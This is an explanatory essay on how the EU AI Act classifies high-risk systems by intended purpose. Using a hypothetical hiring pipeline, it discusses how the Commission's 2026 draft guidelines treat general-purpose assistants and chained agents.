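# Classifying AI Risk by Intended Purpose or by Actual Use When General Models Are Chained into Agents

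## What does it mean to classify an AI system by its intended purpose?

Classifying an AI system by its intended purpose means that the use its supplier states for it determines how strictly it is regulated. The leading example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the Act, software that a company sells for ranking job applicants must meet demanding requirements that don't apply to software it sells for sorting invoices, even if the two products share nearly all their code. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere.

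The main alternative is to classify by actual use, meaning what people do with a system after its release, regardless of the purpose its supplier stated. For a product with one job, the two methods usually produce the same classification. The classifications can differ when a product does many jobs, or when a customer joins several products together.

### The hiring example and its four parties

A hypothetical employer has more job applications than its staff can read. It connects two products to its applicant inbox: a document parser, which turns each CV into a table of degrees, jobs and dates, and a general office assistant, which reads files, searches mail and writes text. Someone in personnel then asks the assistant whom to interview, and it returns a list of names.

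The office assistant runs on a model, the trained component that turns an input into an output. A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks competently, and other companies can build it into many products. A model has no user interface of its own. Once a company adds one, the result is normally an AI system, which the Act defines broadly as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose system is an AI system that serves many purposes, as the office assistant does.

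An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. The assistant behaves as an agent if it opens the mailbox, calls the parser, compares the results and drafts the invitations without further instructions. Agents have no legal category of their own. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the existing definitions of system and model are broad enough to cover them, though it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. Several models, agents and tools form a composed pipeline when the output of one feeds the next, as the parser and the assistant do on a small scale.

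The Act also sorts companies by role. A provider develops a system or a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. An "integrator" is a company that builds a product or pipeline from other companies' models and tools. This is not a term of the Act, and in law such a company may be a provider, a deployer or both.

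| Party | What it contributes | Purpose it states | Role at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | A general-purpose language model | Use in many kinds of product | Provider of a model |
| Assistant vendor | An office assistant that runs on that model | General office work | Provider of a general-purpose system |
| Parser vendor | Software that reads documents | Turning documents into structured data | Provider of a system |
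| Employer | The connection between the two products, and the question about interviews | None in writing | Deployer and integrator |

### Risk levels and the two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's official overview page, *AI Act*, presents the scheme as a pyramid with four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied only since 2 December 2026. High-risk systems come next, followed by systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. The bottom level covers all other systems, and the Act places no special requirements on them.

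General-purpose models fall outside this pyramid. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the Act's timetable, Parliament and the Council of member governments added the chapter on these models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the chapter's rules depend on a model's capabilities. The model maker in the hiring example therefore has its own duties, but high-risk status applies to systems, not models.

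A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation listed in Annex I of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must be such a product or be intended as a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale). AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example.

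Even this route relies partly on the provider's stated purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function if its purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under the new Article 6(1b), a system also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, which the provider's description does not settle.

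The second route, Article 6(2), is the one that matters for hiring. It makes high-risk the uses in Annex III, which spans eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

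To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must be intended for one of the particular uses listed within these areas, not just work in one of them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, treat the list as exhaustive. For employment, it includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It does not cover software that promotes an employer as a pleasant place to work without advertising a vacancy. The Commission can change the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

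A provider whose system does fall under Annex III may still escape through the filter in Article 6(3). This exemption is open to a system that only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
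- prepares the ground for an assessment.

The idea behind all four is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their performance at work from personal data, cannot use the filter. On the Commission's reading, a parser that only converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories would probably pass, because it assigns no weight to the information it extracts.

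A high-risk system is allowed, but its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern the quality of training and testing data, write technical documentation and instructions, and build in logging and the means for human oversight. The system must also reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must carry out or commission a conformity assessment before release, then monitor the system and report serious incidents. Deployers have lighter duties.

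None of this is binding yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, saying that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The European standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026.

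The start dates also exempt much existing software. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the cut-off can keep selling that type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Vendors constantly update office assistants, so how much the exemption matters for these products will depend on what counts as a significant change.

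### How the purpose test works

Article 3(12), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for a system, together with the particular context and conditions it is meant for. An authority can identify that use from what the provider has written and said in instructions, sales and promotional material, statements, and technical documentation. The test is thus less subjective than the word "intended" suggests, because the authority does not have to find out what a company's managers privately had in mind.

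The next definition, in Article 3(13), covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", in the wording that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces. So the legislators did foresee that systems would act on one another in ways their providers had not planned. But they put this under misuse, and misuse matters mainly after a system has become high-risk, when its provider must take it into account in managing risks. For a product with a clear and limited purpose, the bare fact that someone could foresee a dangerous use does not make the product high-risk. (Products for many purposes are harder, since a provider that leaves hiring unmentioned may not have excluded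 it.)

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes in a recital, one of its opening explanatory paragraphs, that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. This matters for agents. When the personnel department asks the assistant to find the best candidates, the assistant has a hiring objective, but its intended purpose is still whatever its vendor's documents state.

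In an easy case, a company builds software that compares CVs with a job description and returns the five best matches. Its manual and website describe that use, which is on the Annex III list. The filter does not exempt the software, because scoring people's suitability is an evaluation and not preparation for one. The company must therefore make the product meet the requirements before the first sale, whether or not any employer ever uses it.

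The company's ranking software still falls under Annex III even if a human recruiter makes the final decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines call intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III, and human involvement cannot change what a system is for. At most, the way people work with a system helps to show that its task is minor enough for the filter.

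The provider is therefore the first to classify its own product. The European Commission expects providers to describe the intended use unambiguously, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the result. A provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to authorities on request. However, Article 6(4) applies these duties only to systems that Annex III covers. A provider that considers its product outside Annex III has nothing to register under that provision, so authorities have no database entry to start from. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

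The hiring example is harder to classify because nobody in the chain has written "ranking job applicants" in a manual or a brochure, even though the employer ends up with much the same thing as the CV-ranking company's customer, a list of people to interview. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* discusses a hypothetical in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but an employee screens CVs with it anyway. In the article, Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, warns of a potential "massive time bomb", because a company that changes a system's purpose like this may become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

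### Where the approach comes from, and the case for it

The legislators took the purpose test for AI from EU product-safety law, in particular the New Legislative Framework, a set of common rules for putting goods on the European market that was adopted in 2008 and supplemented by a further regulation in 2019. Under that framework, a manufacturer works out which requirements apply to its product, shows that the product meets them and affixes the CE marking before selling it. Authorities inspect the market afterwards. Medical-device law works in a similar way. Such a regime has to classify products at the moment of sale, before there is any use to observe, so the manufacturer's account of what the product is for is the obvious basis for classification.

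The first argument for classifying a system by its intended purpose is that the provider learns its duties before release. According to the European Parliament and Council, the high-risk requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Developers deal with most of these problems while they build a system, by choosing the data, running the tests and designing the logs. If classification had to wait for evidence of actual use, the provider of a CV ranker would learn its duties only after employers had used the product to reject applicants, and would then have to repair a finished product. A test of actual use can therefore supplement a check before release but comes too late to replace it. I find no good reply to this argument for single-purpose products.

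The second argument is that the provider knows more about the system and has more control over it than the buyer does. The provider chose the training data and knows how the system performed in testing, while an employer that buys finished software can usually inspect neither. The provider also decides what to advertise and what to warn against. It seems fairer to hold a company to requirements that follow from its own description than to make it answer for every use a customer may invent. The description also stays the same wherever the product is sold, so the same software has the same status in every member state.

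A purpose test also keeps harmless uses out of the high-risk rules. The Commission says most AI systems pose little or no risk, and a harmless product may use the same technology as a dangerous one. Under the draft guidelines, for example, a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, but one that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is. If legislators had classified systems by capability alone, the high-risk rules would have covered every office assistant, even those used only to summarise meetings, because a language model can compare two CVs.

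These arguments are strong when a provider can state a fairly narrow purpose and customers mostly keep to it, as with a lift controller or a dedicated CV ranker. The second argument depends most on this condition, because it assumes that whoever knows how the system works also knows what it is for. In the hiring example, the employer knows what the list of names is for, but the companies that built the software may never learn that the list exists.

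## When does a general-purpose assistant count as intended for high-risk uses?

The vendor in the hiring example sells its office assistant for general office work. The assistant can also rank job applicants, and the vendor has never told customers whether they may use it that way. Whether the vendor is selling a high-risk system depends on how an authority reads a purpose as wide as "general office work". The AI Act contains no special rule for this. In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission proposed treating high-risk uses as intended when a provider presents a system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently rule those uses out.

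### The objection of 2023

While the Act was still a proposal, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that systems such as ChatGPT differ from the AI it was written for, because developers don't build them for a specific context and vast numbers of people can easily use them for their own purposes. The Act defines intended purpose by context and conditions of use, so a provider whose product has no particular context has very little to classify.

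In December 2022 the Council proposed applying the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that *may* be used for a high-risk purpose, unless its provider excluded all such uses in good faith. Hacker, Engel and Mauer objected in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that the rule would cover almost every large language model, since such a model can nearly always serve some high-risk use. Its maker would then have to manage the risks of every conceivable application. They preferred to regulate the concrete high-risk applications.

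The legislators dropped the Council's rule. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, but the ordinary definition of intended purpose applies to general-purpose *systems*. The problem remained in 2025, when the Commission consulted on high-risk classification and asked specifically how intended purpose relates to general-purpose AI systems, according to the contribution of Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group.

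Under Article 3(12), intended purpose refers to the use intended by the provider, so a general-purpose assistant already has a purpose when the vendor sells it. Paragraph 12 is about that original purpose. A customer can change the purpose, and may become a provider by doing so. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, starts from the view that the user defines the intended purpose by determining the specific use, which is hard to square with Article 3(12). On a view like this, a product sold for general use cannot be high-risk until a customer gives it a high-risk job.

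### Paragraph 12 step by step

An authority that follows paragraph 12 begins with the vendor's documents. The European Commission lists instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. Article 3(12) does not mention contracts, terms of service or usage policies by name. Including them can help or hurt a vendor, because both a ban in the terms of service and a permissive usage policy become evidence of what the vendor intended.

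The authority then checks whether these documents present the system as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions. If they do, it checks whether the vendor has restricted the system's purpose or excluded high-risk uses. If the vendor has not done so consistently, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, and the system as high-risk. This applies "in particular" to high-risk uses that the system can perform and that a vendor could reasonably foresee.

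Under paragraph 12, a vendor cannot rely on a disclaimer that excludes high-risk uses if the product's overall presentation, examples or positioning in effect provide for or promote those uses. The vendor must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

Because the Commission uses the word "deemed", an authority can treat an assistant as intended for hiring if the vendor describes it broadly and without adequate limits, even if the vendor never recommends it for that use. DLA Piper says this is in effect a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may be hard to rebut. Its examples of multi-purpose systems include Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT.

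For the Annex III uses that involve evaluating people, the European Commission considers it irrelevant whether evaluation is the system's sole purpose or one of several. The vendor therefore can't rely on hiring being a tiny part of what its customers do. The filter would probably not help either, because an assistant that assesses applicants from their personal data is profiling them.

### Three versions of the same assistant

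Suppose the assistant's vendor is choosing between three sets of documents. The software is the same in each case, except for the refusal in the last row.

| Sales material | Terms, manual and technical documentation | Likely status under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|
| "One assistant for all your company's work", with no example from hiring | Silent on high-risk uses | High-risk |
| The same slogan, and a customer story about a personnel department that shortlists applicants in minutes | A ban on use in recruitment | High-risk |
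| Drafting, search and meeting summaries, with a notice that the product is not for evaluating people or for any other Annex III use | The same limits throughout; the assistant declines requests to rank applicants | Not high-risk |

The customer story is the easiest case. The definition in Article 3(12) includes sales material, so an authority could reach the same result without paragraph 12. The vendor has told personnel departments that the product is for shortlisting, even if its terms say otherwise. DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose AI promote it for human resources, recruitment, legal research or decisions in the public sector. A ready-made prompt inside the product called "Compare these CVs" would probably also count as an example that promotes the use, even if the marketing never mentions it.

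The other vendor promises help with all the company's work but never mentions hiring or job applicants. Before the draft guidelines, it could have argued that it had not specified any Annex III use and so had nothing to assess. Under paragraph 12, that omission counts against the vendor, which is the main thing the paragraph adds to the Act.

The restricted version is the safest legally, but it loses the vendor sales because each exclusion removes a use that a competitor may offer. Excluding recruitment is not enough, since the same assistant could mark exams, assess borrowers or help decide who receives welfare benefits. The vendor must either list all these uses or describe a purpose specific enough to rule them out. If an employer ranks applicants despite the limits, the employer may take on a provider's duties for the resulting high-risk system.

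A fourth combination is probably common and harder to classify. The vendor promises help with all the company's work in its brochure, excludes every Annex III use in its terms, and promotes no such use in any of its material. The warning about disclaimers therefore does not apply directly. But the brochure omits the limits, so the vendor has not described them across all its materials. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the response of a trade association for business software companies, asks for examples of when limits in contracts and documentation are enough. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) asks for sample wording, a self-assessment template and a checklist. These requests are reasonable, because a small vendor can't tell from the draft whether a ban in its terms also has to appear on its home page.

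Some usage policies set conditions on high-risk uses instead of excluding them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade customers to automate high-stakes decisions in employment, credit and several other areas without human review, and Anthropic's policy of September 2025 put conditions on some hiring uses. Such conditions may well make a use safer, but the vendor still allows it. The Commission holds that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so requiring human review would not take ranking applicants out of the intended purpose. The requirement could even count against the vendor, as proof that it had considered hiring and decided to permit it. A company that wants to stay outside the high-risk rules would need a policy that prohibits such uses, and marketing that matches.

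### Capability, purpose and misuse

Paragraph 12 fits awkwardly with the Act's distinction between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 10, the European Commission repeats that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Yet under paragraph 12, a use is more likely to fall *inside* the intended purpose if it is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry complains that this makes the two concepts difficult to tell apart. AFME, which represents large banks in Europe's financial markets, calls the result "classification by capability" in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026).

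Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, classification depends first on how the vendor presents the product. A company that builds a meeting summariser on a powerful language model, and sells it only as a meeting summariser, does not have a high-risk product just because the model could also compare CVs. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response on behalf of small software developers, treats paragraph 12 as support for this position and asks the Commission to confirm that a clearly limited product does not become high-risk because of the underlying model's wider abilities.

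AFME's description is much more accurate for general-purpose assistants. Vendors sell these assistants on their breadth, so nearly all of them will meet the condition about presentation. Those that do are high-risk if they can perform the high-risk task and the vendor has not adequately ruled it out.

The draft's treatment of purpose in Annex III seems at first to contradict this. In paragraph 77, the European Commission says that "intended to be used" refers to the intended purpose as the provider defines it. If that purpose does not include an Annex III use, the system cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). In a footnote about software for evaluating tenders, the Commission likewise says that theoretical capability alone does not make a system high-risk.

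Paragraph 77 can be reconciled with paragraph 12, to which it indirectly refers. The provider defines the purpose, and paragraph 12 is a rule for reading a definition that has no clear boundary. If a provider writes that its assistant is "for any task", that includes ranking applicants, so the authority is applying the provider's own definition. The reconciliation is less convincing if the provider writes "for everyday office work", because someone has to decide whether that includes choosing whom to interview. Under paragraph 77 the provider should decide, but under paragraph 12 the authority decides if the provider has not.

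Annex III covers systems intended to influence how people vote. In the part of the draft on elections, the Commission explains that such a system must be aimed at electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable of it", as quoted in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy. A general recommender system that happens to show people political content is therefore outside the category, even though it may affect their opinions.

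The Commission exempts general-purpose chatbots that have sufficient safeguards, such as replying that they cannot give voting advice or providing only neutral facts about parties and voting procedures. EPD infers that a general-purpose chatbot without such a safeguard can count as a voter-advice tool. It welcomes the idea but finds it "somewhat buried in the drafting", and wants the Commission to state explicitly which safeguards are enough.

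So the Commission looks for limits in a vendor's documents in one part of the draft and in the product's behaviour in another. It would be sensible to count both. AFME asks the Commission to consider technical restrictions when it assesses intended purpose, and the third version of the assistant shows why. An inspector can test a refusal by typing in the request, whereas a clause in the terms may have no effect on what customers do. A refusal isn't conclusive, because the employer could ask for a summary of each applicant's strengths and put the summaries in order itself, so an assistant that blocks the word "rank" may still help to select people. But a vendor that trains or configures its product to decline a use gives better evidence of its intentions than one that only adds a sentence to its terms.

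### Whether guidance can go this far

The guidelines are not binding and cannot change the Act. An authority that ordered the vendor to treat its assistant as high-risk would have to justify the order under the text of Article 3(12).

The wording of Article 3(12) gives the vendor a respectable argument. The definition refers to a use "intended by the provider", to a *specific* context and conditions, and to what the provider has *specified* in its information, whereas "all your company's work" specifies almost nothing. AFME similarly argues that there must be some intention on the provider's part, and that classification should not depend on "documentary omissions alone". The legislative history also supports the vendor. Paragraph 12 closely resembles the rule the Council proposed in 2022, though it applies only to systems presented as broadly applicable. A court might well question whether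 the Commission should be able to use guidance to bring back much of what the legislators left out of the Act.

Good arguments also support the Commission's reading. The definition relies on what a provider tells its customers, and a customer who reads that an assistant is suitable for all the company's work will reasonably conclude that this includes work in the personnel department. If a broad description could never specify a purpose, a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product vaguely, which would defeat the point of requiring a description.

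Article 25(1)(c) is also relevant but doesn't decisively support either side. It makes a customer the provider if the customer changes the purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk" so that the system becomes high-risk. It expressly covers general-purpose systems. BSA concludes that a customer makes such a change whenever it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. BSA adds that a vendor cannot be said to meet the high-risk criteria at the time of sale, when classification must take place.

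This goes further than Article 25(1)(c), which shows that the legislators expected some general-purpose systems, but not necessarily all, to be outside the high-risk category when sold. The provision would still apply under paragraph 12, for example when an employer uses a system for recruitment despite a clear and consistent ban on that use. A customer who uses a product as its brochure suggests does not change its purpose.

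BSA also maintains that paragraph 12, together with two others, would "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. AFME similarly argues that the Act deliberately places general-purpose models or systems and high-risk systems under separate regimes. Neither argument is strong as it stands, because the separate chapter covers general-purpose *models*. The Act defines general-purpose *systems* but assigns them no risk level of their own, and Article 25 presupposes that such a system can be high-risk. The office assistant can therefore be both a general-purpose system and a high-risk system.

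The Commission has a strong case for disregarding a disclaimer that the vendor's own advertising contradicts, because the statutory definition of intended purpose includes advertising. Its case is weaker when it infers a high-risk purpose from a broad slogan and the vendor's silence about high-risk uses. A court could accept that inference for a vendor that promises help with *any* task, and reject it for one that offers help with letters, calendars and "other office work".

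The guidelines may matter a good deal in practice until a court rules. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day, another law firm, expects them to become a benchmark even though they are not binding. Few vendors will want to be the test case, so most will probably adjust their documents to fit the final version.

### Loophole or overreach

Supporters of a broad reading worry that providers can choose their own classification. EPD had earlier concluded that the Act's requirement of intention made it very difficult to apply the high-risk rules on elections to almost any AI application. It considers the draft guidelines a clear improvement, with a much broader scope than it expected. The same worry applies to hiring. If a vendor could keep its assistant outside Annex III by saying nothing about hiring, it could sell the assistant to thousands of personnel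 departments without testing whether it treats applicants fairly. The duty to test would fall, if on anyone, on employers who may not know that they have become providers.

Industry groups fear that nearly every assistant will become high-risk. When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups saw a danger of covering too many systems, including general-purpose AI. Hacker, Engel and Mauer raised the practical objection in 2023. A vendor whose assistant is deemed to cover all of Annex III would have to manage the risks of hiring, lending, marking exams and much else before its first sale, even if most customers only wanted help with their email.

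Both sides may be overestimating how many assistants would count as high-risk. A vendor facing that workload could much more easily exclude Annex III uses in all its documents and delete the customer stories about recruitment. If most vendors do this, paragraph 12 will lead to long lists of forbidden uses and rather few high-risk assistants. Employers would still get a clear warning, and vendors could no longer profit from promoting a use that their terms prohibit. But an employer could still ask the assistant whom to interview, and would then have duties it is poorly equipped to meet.

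Banks mostly buy AI systems, and the presumption would put more responsibility on vendors, but AFME opposes it on the banks' behalf because a product's status also affects its buyers. If a vendor failed to exclude high-risk uses properly, a bank that used the assistant only to draft letters could become the deployer of a high-risk system, with checks to carry out and non-compliance to report. AFME takes this position even though it says that buyers of general-purpose AI typically lack access to the training data, the design choices and the results of fairness and robustness tests, which taken alone is an argument for holding the vendor responsible.

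Branding makes this problem worse. Under Article 25(1)(a), a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market may become its provider. A bank might buy a general assistant, add its own logo and offer it to staff for harmless tasks. If the original vendor's exclusions were inadequate, the bank could take on the duties of a high-risk provider for uses it never wanted. AFME asks the Commission how such a company can protect itself, and the draft contains no answer. A natural remedy would be to let the bank narrow the purpose in its own documents, provided it does so as clearly as paragraph 12 requires of the vendor.

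As a general solution, AFME would prefer to reverse the default, so that a system would count as unsuitable for high-risk uses unless its provider expressly indicated otherwise. An authority could presume a high-risk purpose only with positive evidence that the provider promoted or facilitated it. This rule would still cover the vendor with the customer story about shortlisting. It would exempt a vendor that promises help with everything and does not mention hiring, which is the kind of case on which AFME and the Commission mainly disagree.

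On that point the Commission has the better policy argument, even if its legal argument is uncertain. Excluding a use costs a vendor little beyond lost sales, and a vendor that wants those sales has an interest in the use. The case for penalising a vendor that fails to exclude a use is weaker, though, when the use is remote. A vendor of office software can easily foresee that customers will sort CVs with it, but it is less obvious that the vendor should have to think of asylum applications. AFME suggests that classification should reflect the actual likelihood of high-risk use, not theoretical capability. The draft's reference to reasonably foreseeable uses could achieve this if the Commission made foreseeability a firm condition. At present the words "in particular" leave open whether a vendor must also exclude uses that nobody would expect.

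Not all civil society groups want vendors to bear full responsibility. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* summarises the response from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, which argues that a deployer can turn a general-purpose model to a high-risk use its provider never had in mind. The group wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes over the provider's responsibilities. BSA also wants this clarified, but would always make the customer responsible. The two organisations disagree about human review. BSA asks for lenient treatment of tools whose output needs substantive human interpretation, while CDT Europe warns that people may defer too readily to a machine's suggestions even when they formally make the decision.

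The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry proposes a milder form of protection for vendors. Companies that document their system's purpose and functions openly and in good faith could rely on their own assessment, and authorities would sanction only deliberate misrepresentation. Because paragraph 12 is so open to interpretation, there is a good case for not fining a company over an honest disagreement about its promotional material. But the protection should end once an authority has told the company that its reading is wrong. Otherwise, writing the vaguest documents would again be the safest way to avoid sanctions.

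### The status of the guidelines

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. In September, EPD expected the European Commission to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December, so paragraph 12 remains a proposal, and it is not yet known which objections the Commission will accept. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain in more detail when a customer's new use of a general-purpose system makes the customer the provider.

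## When several agents and tools are chained, what is classified?

Each vendor in the hiring example can largely decide how its own product is classified by how it describes that product. But the employer's list of people to interview comes from the two products working together, and neither vendor has described that combination. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes classifying such combinations as a whole. AI systems that together materially influence a decision about a person would count as one system, even if some of them do only clerical work.

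### The combined-system rule

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, several AI systems are classified as one when they are part of a more complex system and their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". If the components are configured for an Annex III use, the combined system is high-risk. A module that would pass the filter on its own loses its exemption if the overall configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The European Commission says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting up a system.

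Suppose a company splits its CV ranker into three tools. One extracts each applicant's years of experience, another marks whether that figure meets the job's minimum, and the third sorts a table by any column. Each tool looks like office software, but when run in sequence, they rank applicants. An authority that follows paragraph 75 would assess the three together, so the company would gain nothing by splitting the ranker.

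The rule also covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of agents that provide data to a decision-making system.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The condition about feeding outputs is the harder one to meet, because most of what happens before a decision feeds into it. A CV parser sold as a separate product, with its own price and contract, may still fail this condition because a ranker uses the table it produces.

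In paragraph 90 the European Commission repeats the rule more loosely. A system that meets one of the filter's conditions is still high-risk if it belongs to a combination of the kind just described, *or* if it is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The second alternative does not mention influence on a decision. Taken literally, it would make the filter unavailable to every recruitment tool that an agent calls, even one that only acknowledges applications. This is probably a drafting error. The paragraph refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, not combined systems, so the Commission presumably meant paragraph 75 and its conditions.

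The two paragraphs also differ on whether the combination (paragraph 75) or the part (paragraph 90) becomes high-risk. Under paragraph 90, the vendor of a CV parser could owe all the duties of a high-risk provider because a customer attached a ranker to its product. Yet the vendor must classify its parser before release, when it can't know what customers will attach. The more sensible reading is that a part loses its exemption only if its vendor intends it for such a combination, for instance if the vendor sells it as a plug-in for ranking software.

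### The filter's conditions and the profiling exception

A general document parser sold for invoices and contracts has no Annex III purpose, so it does not need the filter. A parser sold to recruiters for CVs probably does need it. The system only has to meet one of the filter's four conditions, and the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

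A *narrow procedural task* can include changing the format of data, sorting documents into fixed categories or detecting duplicates, but not making a value judgement. In the draft's visa example, software can scan files, convert them to text and put them in folders marked "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". It would lose the exemption if it labelled documents as more or less useful, hid some of them or assessed an applicant's credibility.

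A system *improves the result of a completed human activity* only if a person has already finished that result and the system refines it without replacing it. Software that flags contradictions in a recruiter's finished assessment would qualify, but software that checks the assessment and produces a substantially different one would not.

The condition on *decision-making patterns* is less strict. A system may compare a completed assessment with earlier decisions, and a person may change the assessment after reconsidering everything that went into it. But the system may not derive criteria from the earlier decisions and propose a new assessment.

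A *preparatory task* takes place before the assessment starts. Indexing, searching and linking documents are the standard examples. The European Commission treats output as preparatory if it gives the decision-maker general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not if it gives a recommendation or evaluation in the particular case.

A system that profiles people cannot use the filter. Profiling has three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability. AI processing is always automated, so only the other two need checking. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without making a prediction or judgement about them.

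One of the draft's examples is a tool that checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy. The tool could meet the condition on decision-making patterns, but it cannot use the filter because it also evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews, which counts as profiling them. A tool that audits anonymised past decisions without assessing any identifiable recruiter or applicant remains exempt. In practice, the profiling exception means that recruitment software can use the filter mainly when it handles applications without judging the applicants.

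### The hiring example, part by part

Suppose the employer's pipeline has four steps. The parser puts each CV into tabular form, and the assistant then writes a five-line summary of each applicant, ranks the applicants and schedules the interviews. The table classifies each step first as a separate product sold to personnel departments, then as part of the pipeline, assuming the pipeline's purpose is to select people for interview.

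| Part | Likely status alone | Likely status in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Exempt, because it changes the format without judging anyone | Part of the high-risk system, because it feeds the ranking |
| Summariser | Exempt if it only repeats facts, high-risk if it evaluates applicants | Part of the high-risk system |
| Ranker | High-risk, because it evaluates and profiles applicants | Part of the high-risk system |
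| Scheduler | Exempt, because its task is purely logistical | Still exempt if it is separable and has no effect on who is chosen |

In a European Commission example that closely resembles the parser, software that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search is exempt. But a tool that searches such databases, job boards and social media using a recruiter's criteria, and returns a shortlist, is high-risk. The two products may contain much the same technology, but the second does the searching and shortlisting that the first leaves to a recruiter.

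The summariser is the hardest part to classify. The Commission accepts that software displaying an unaltered employment history may not evaluate anyone. But a five-line summary of a four-page CV leaves out most of it, which affects what the recruiter learns. The draft also counts "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk output. A summary that describes someone as "an experienced manager with weak technical skills" comes close to such a profile, and it evaluates a person from personal data. A vendor could instruct the software to repeat only dates, employers and degrees, but a language model may not always follow that instruction.

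The scheduler normally acts after the recruiter has chosen, so it doesn't affect the choice. It would if it offered eight interview slots in order of rank until they ran out, because some applicants would then never be invited. A separate calendar product that receives the final list can keep its exemption, but when the assistant ranks applicants and sends invitations in one uninterrupted run, it is hard to see how an authority could separate the scheduling from the ranking.

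The pipeline could still be high-risk without the ranker. Suppose the parser fails to recognise a foreign degree and leaves the field empty. The summariser then describes the applicant as having no degree, and a recruiter who reads only summaries rejects the application. The parser and summariser each perform a task that sounds clerical, but their combined output determines the outcome.

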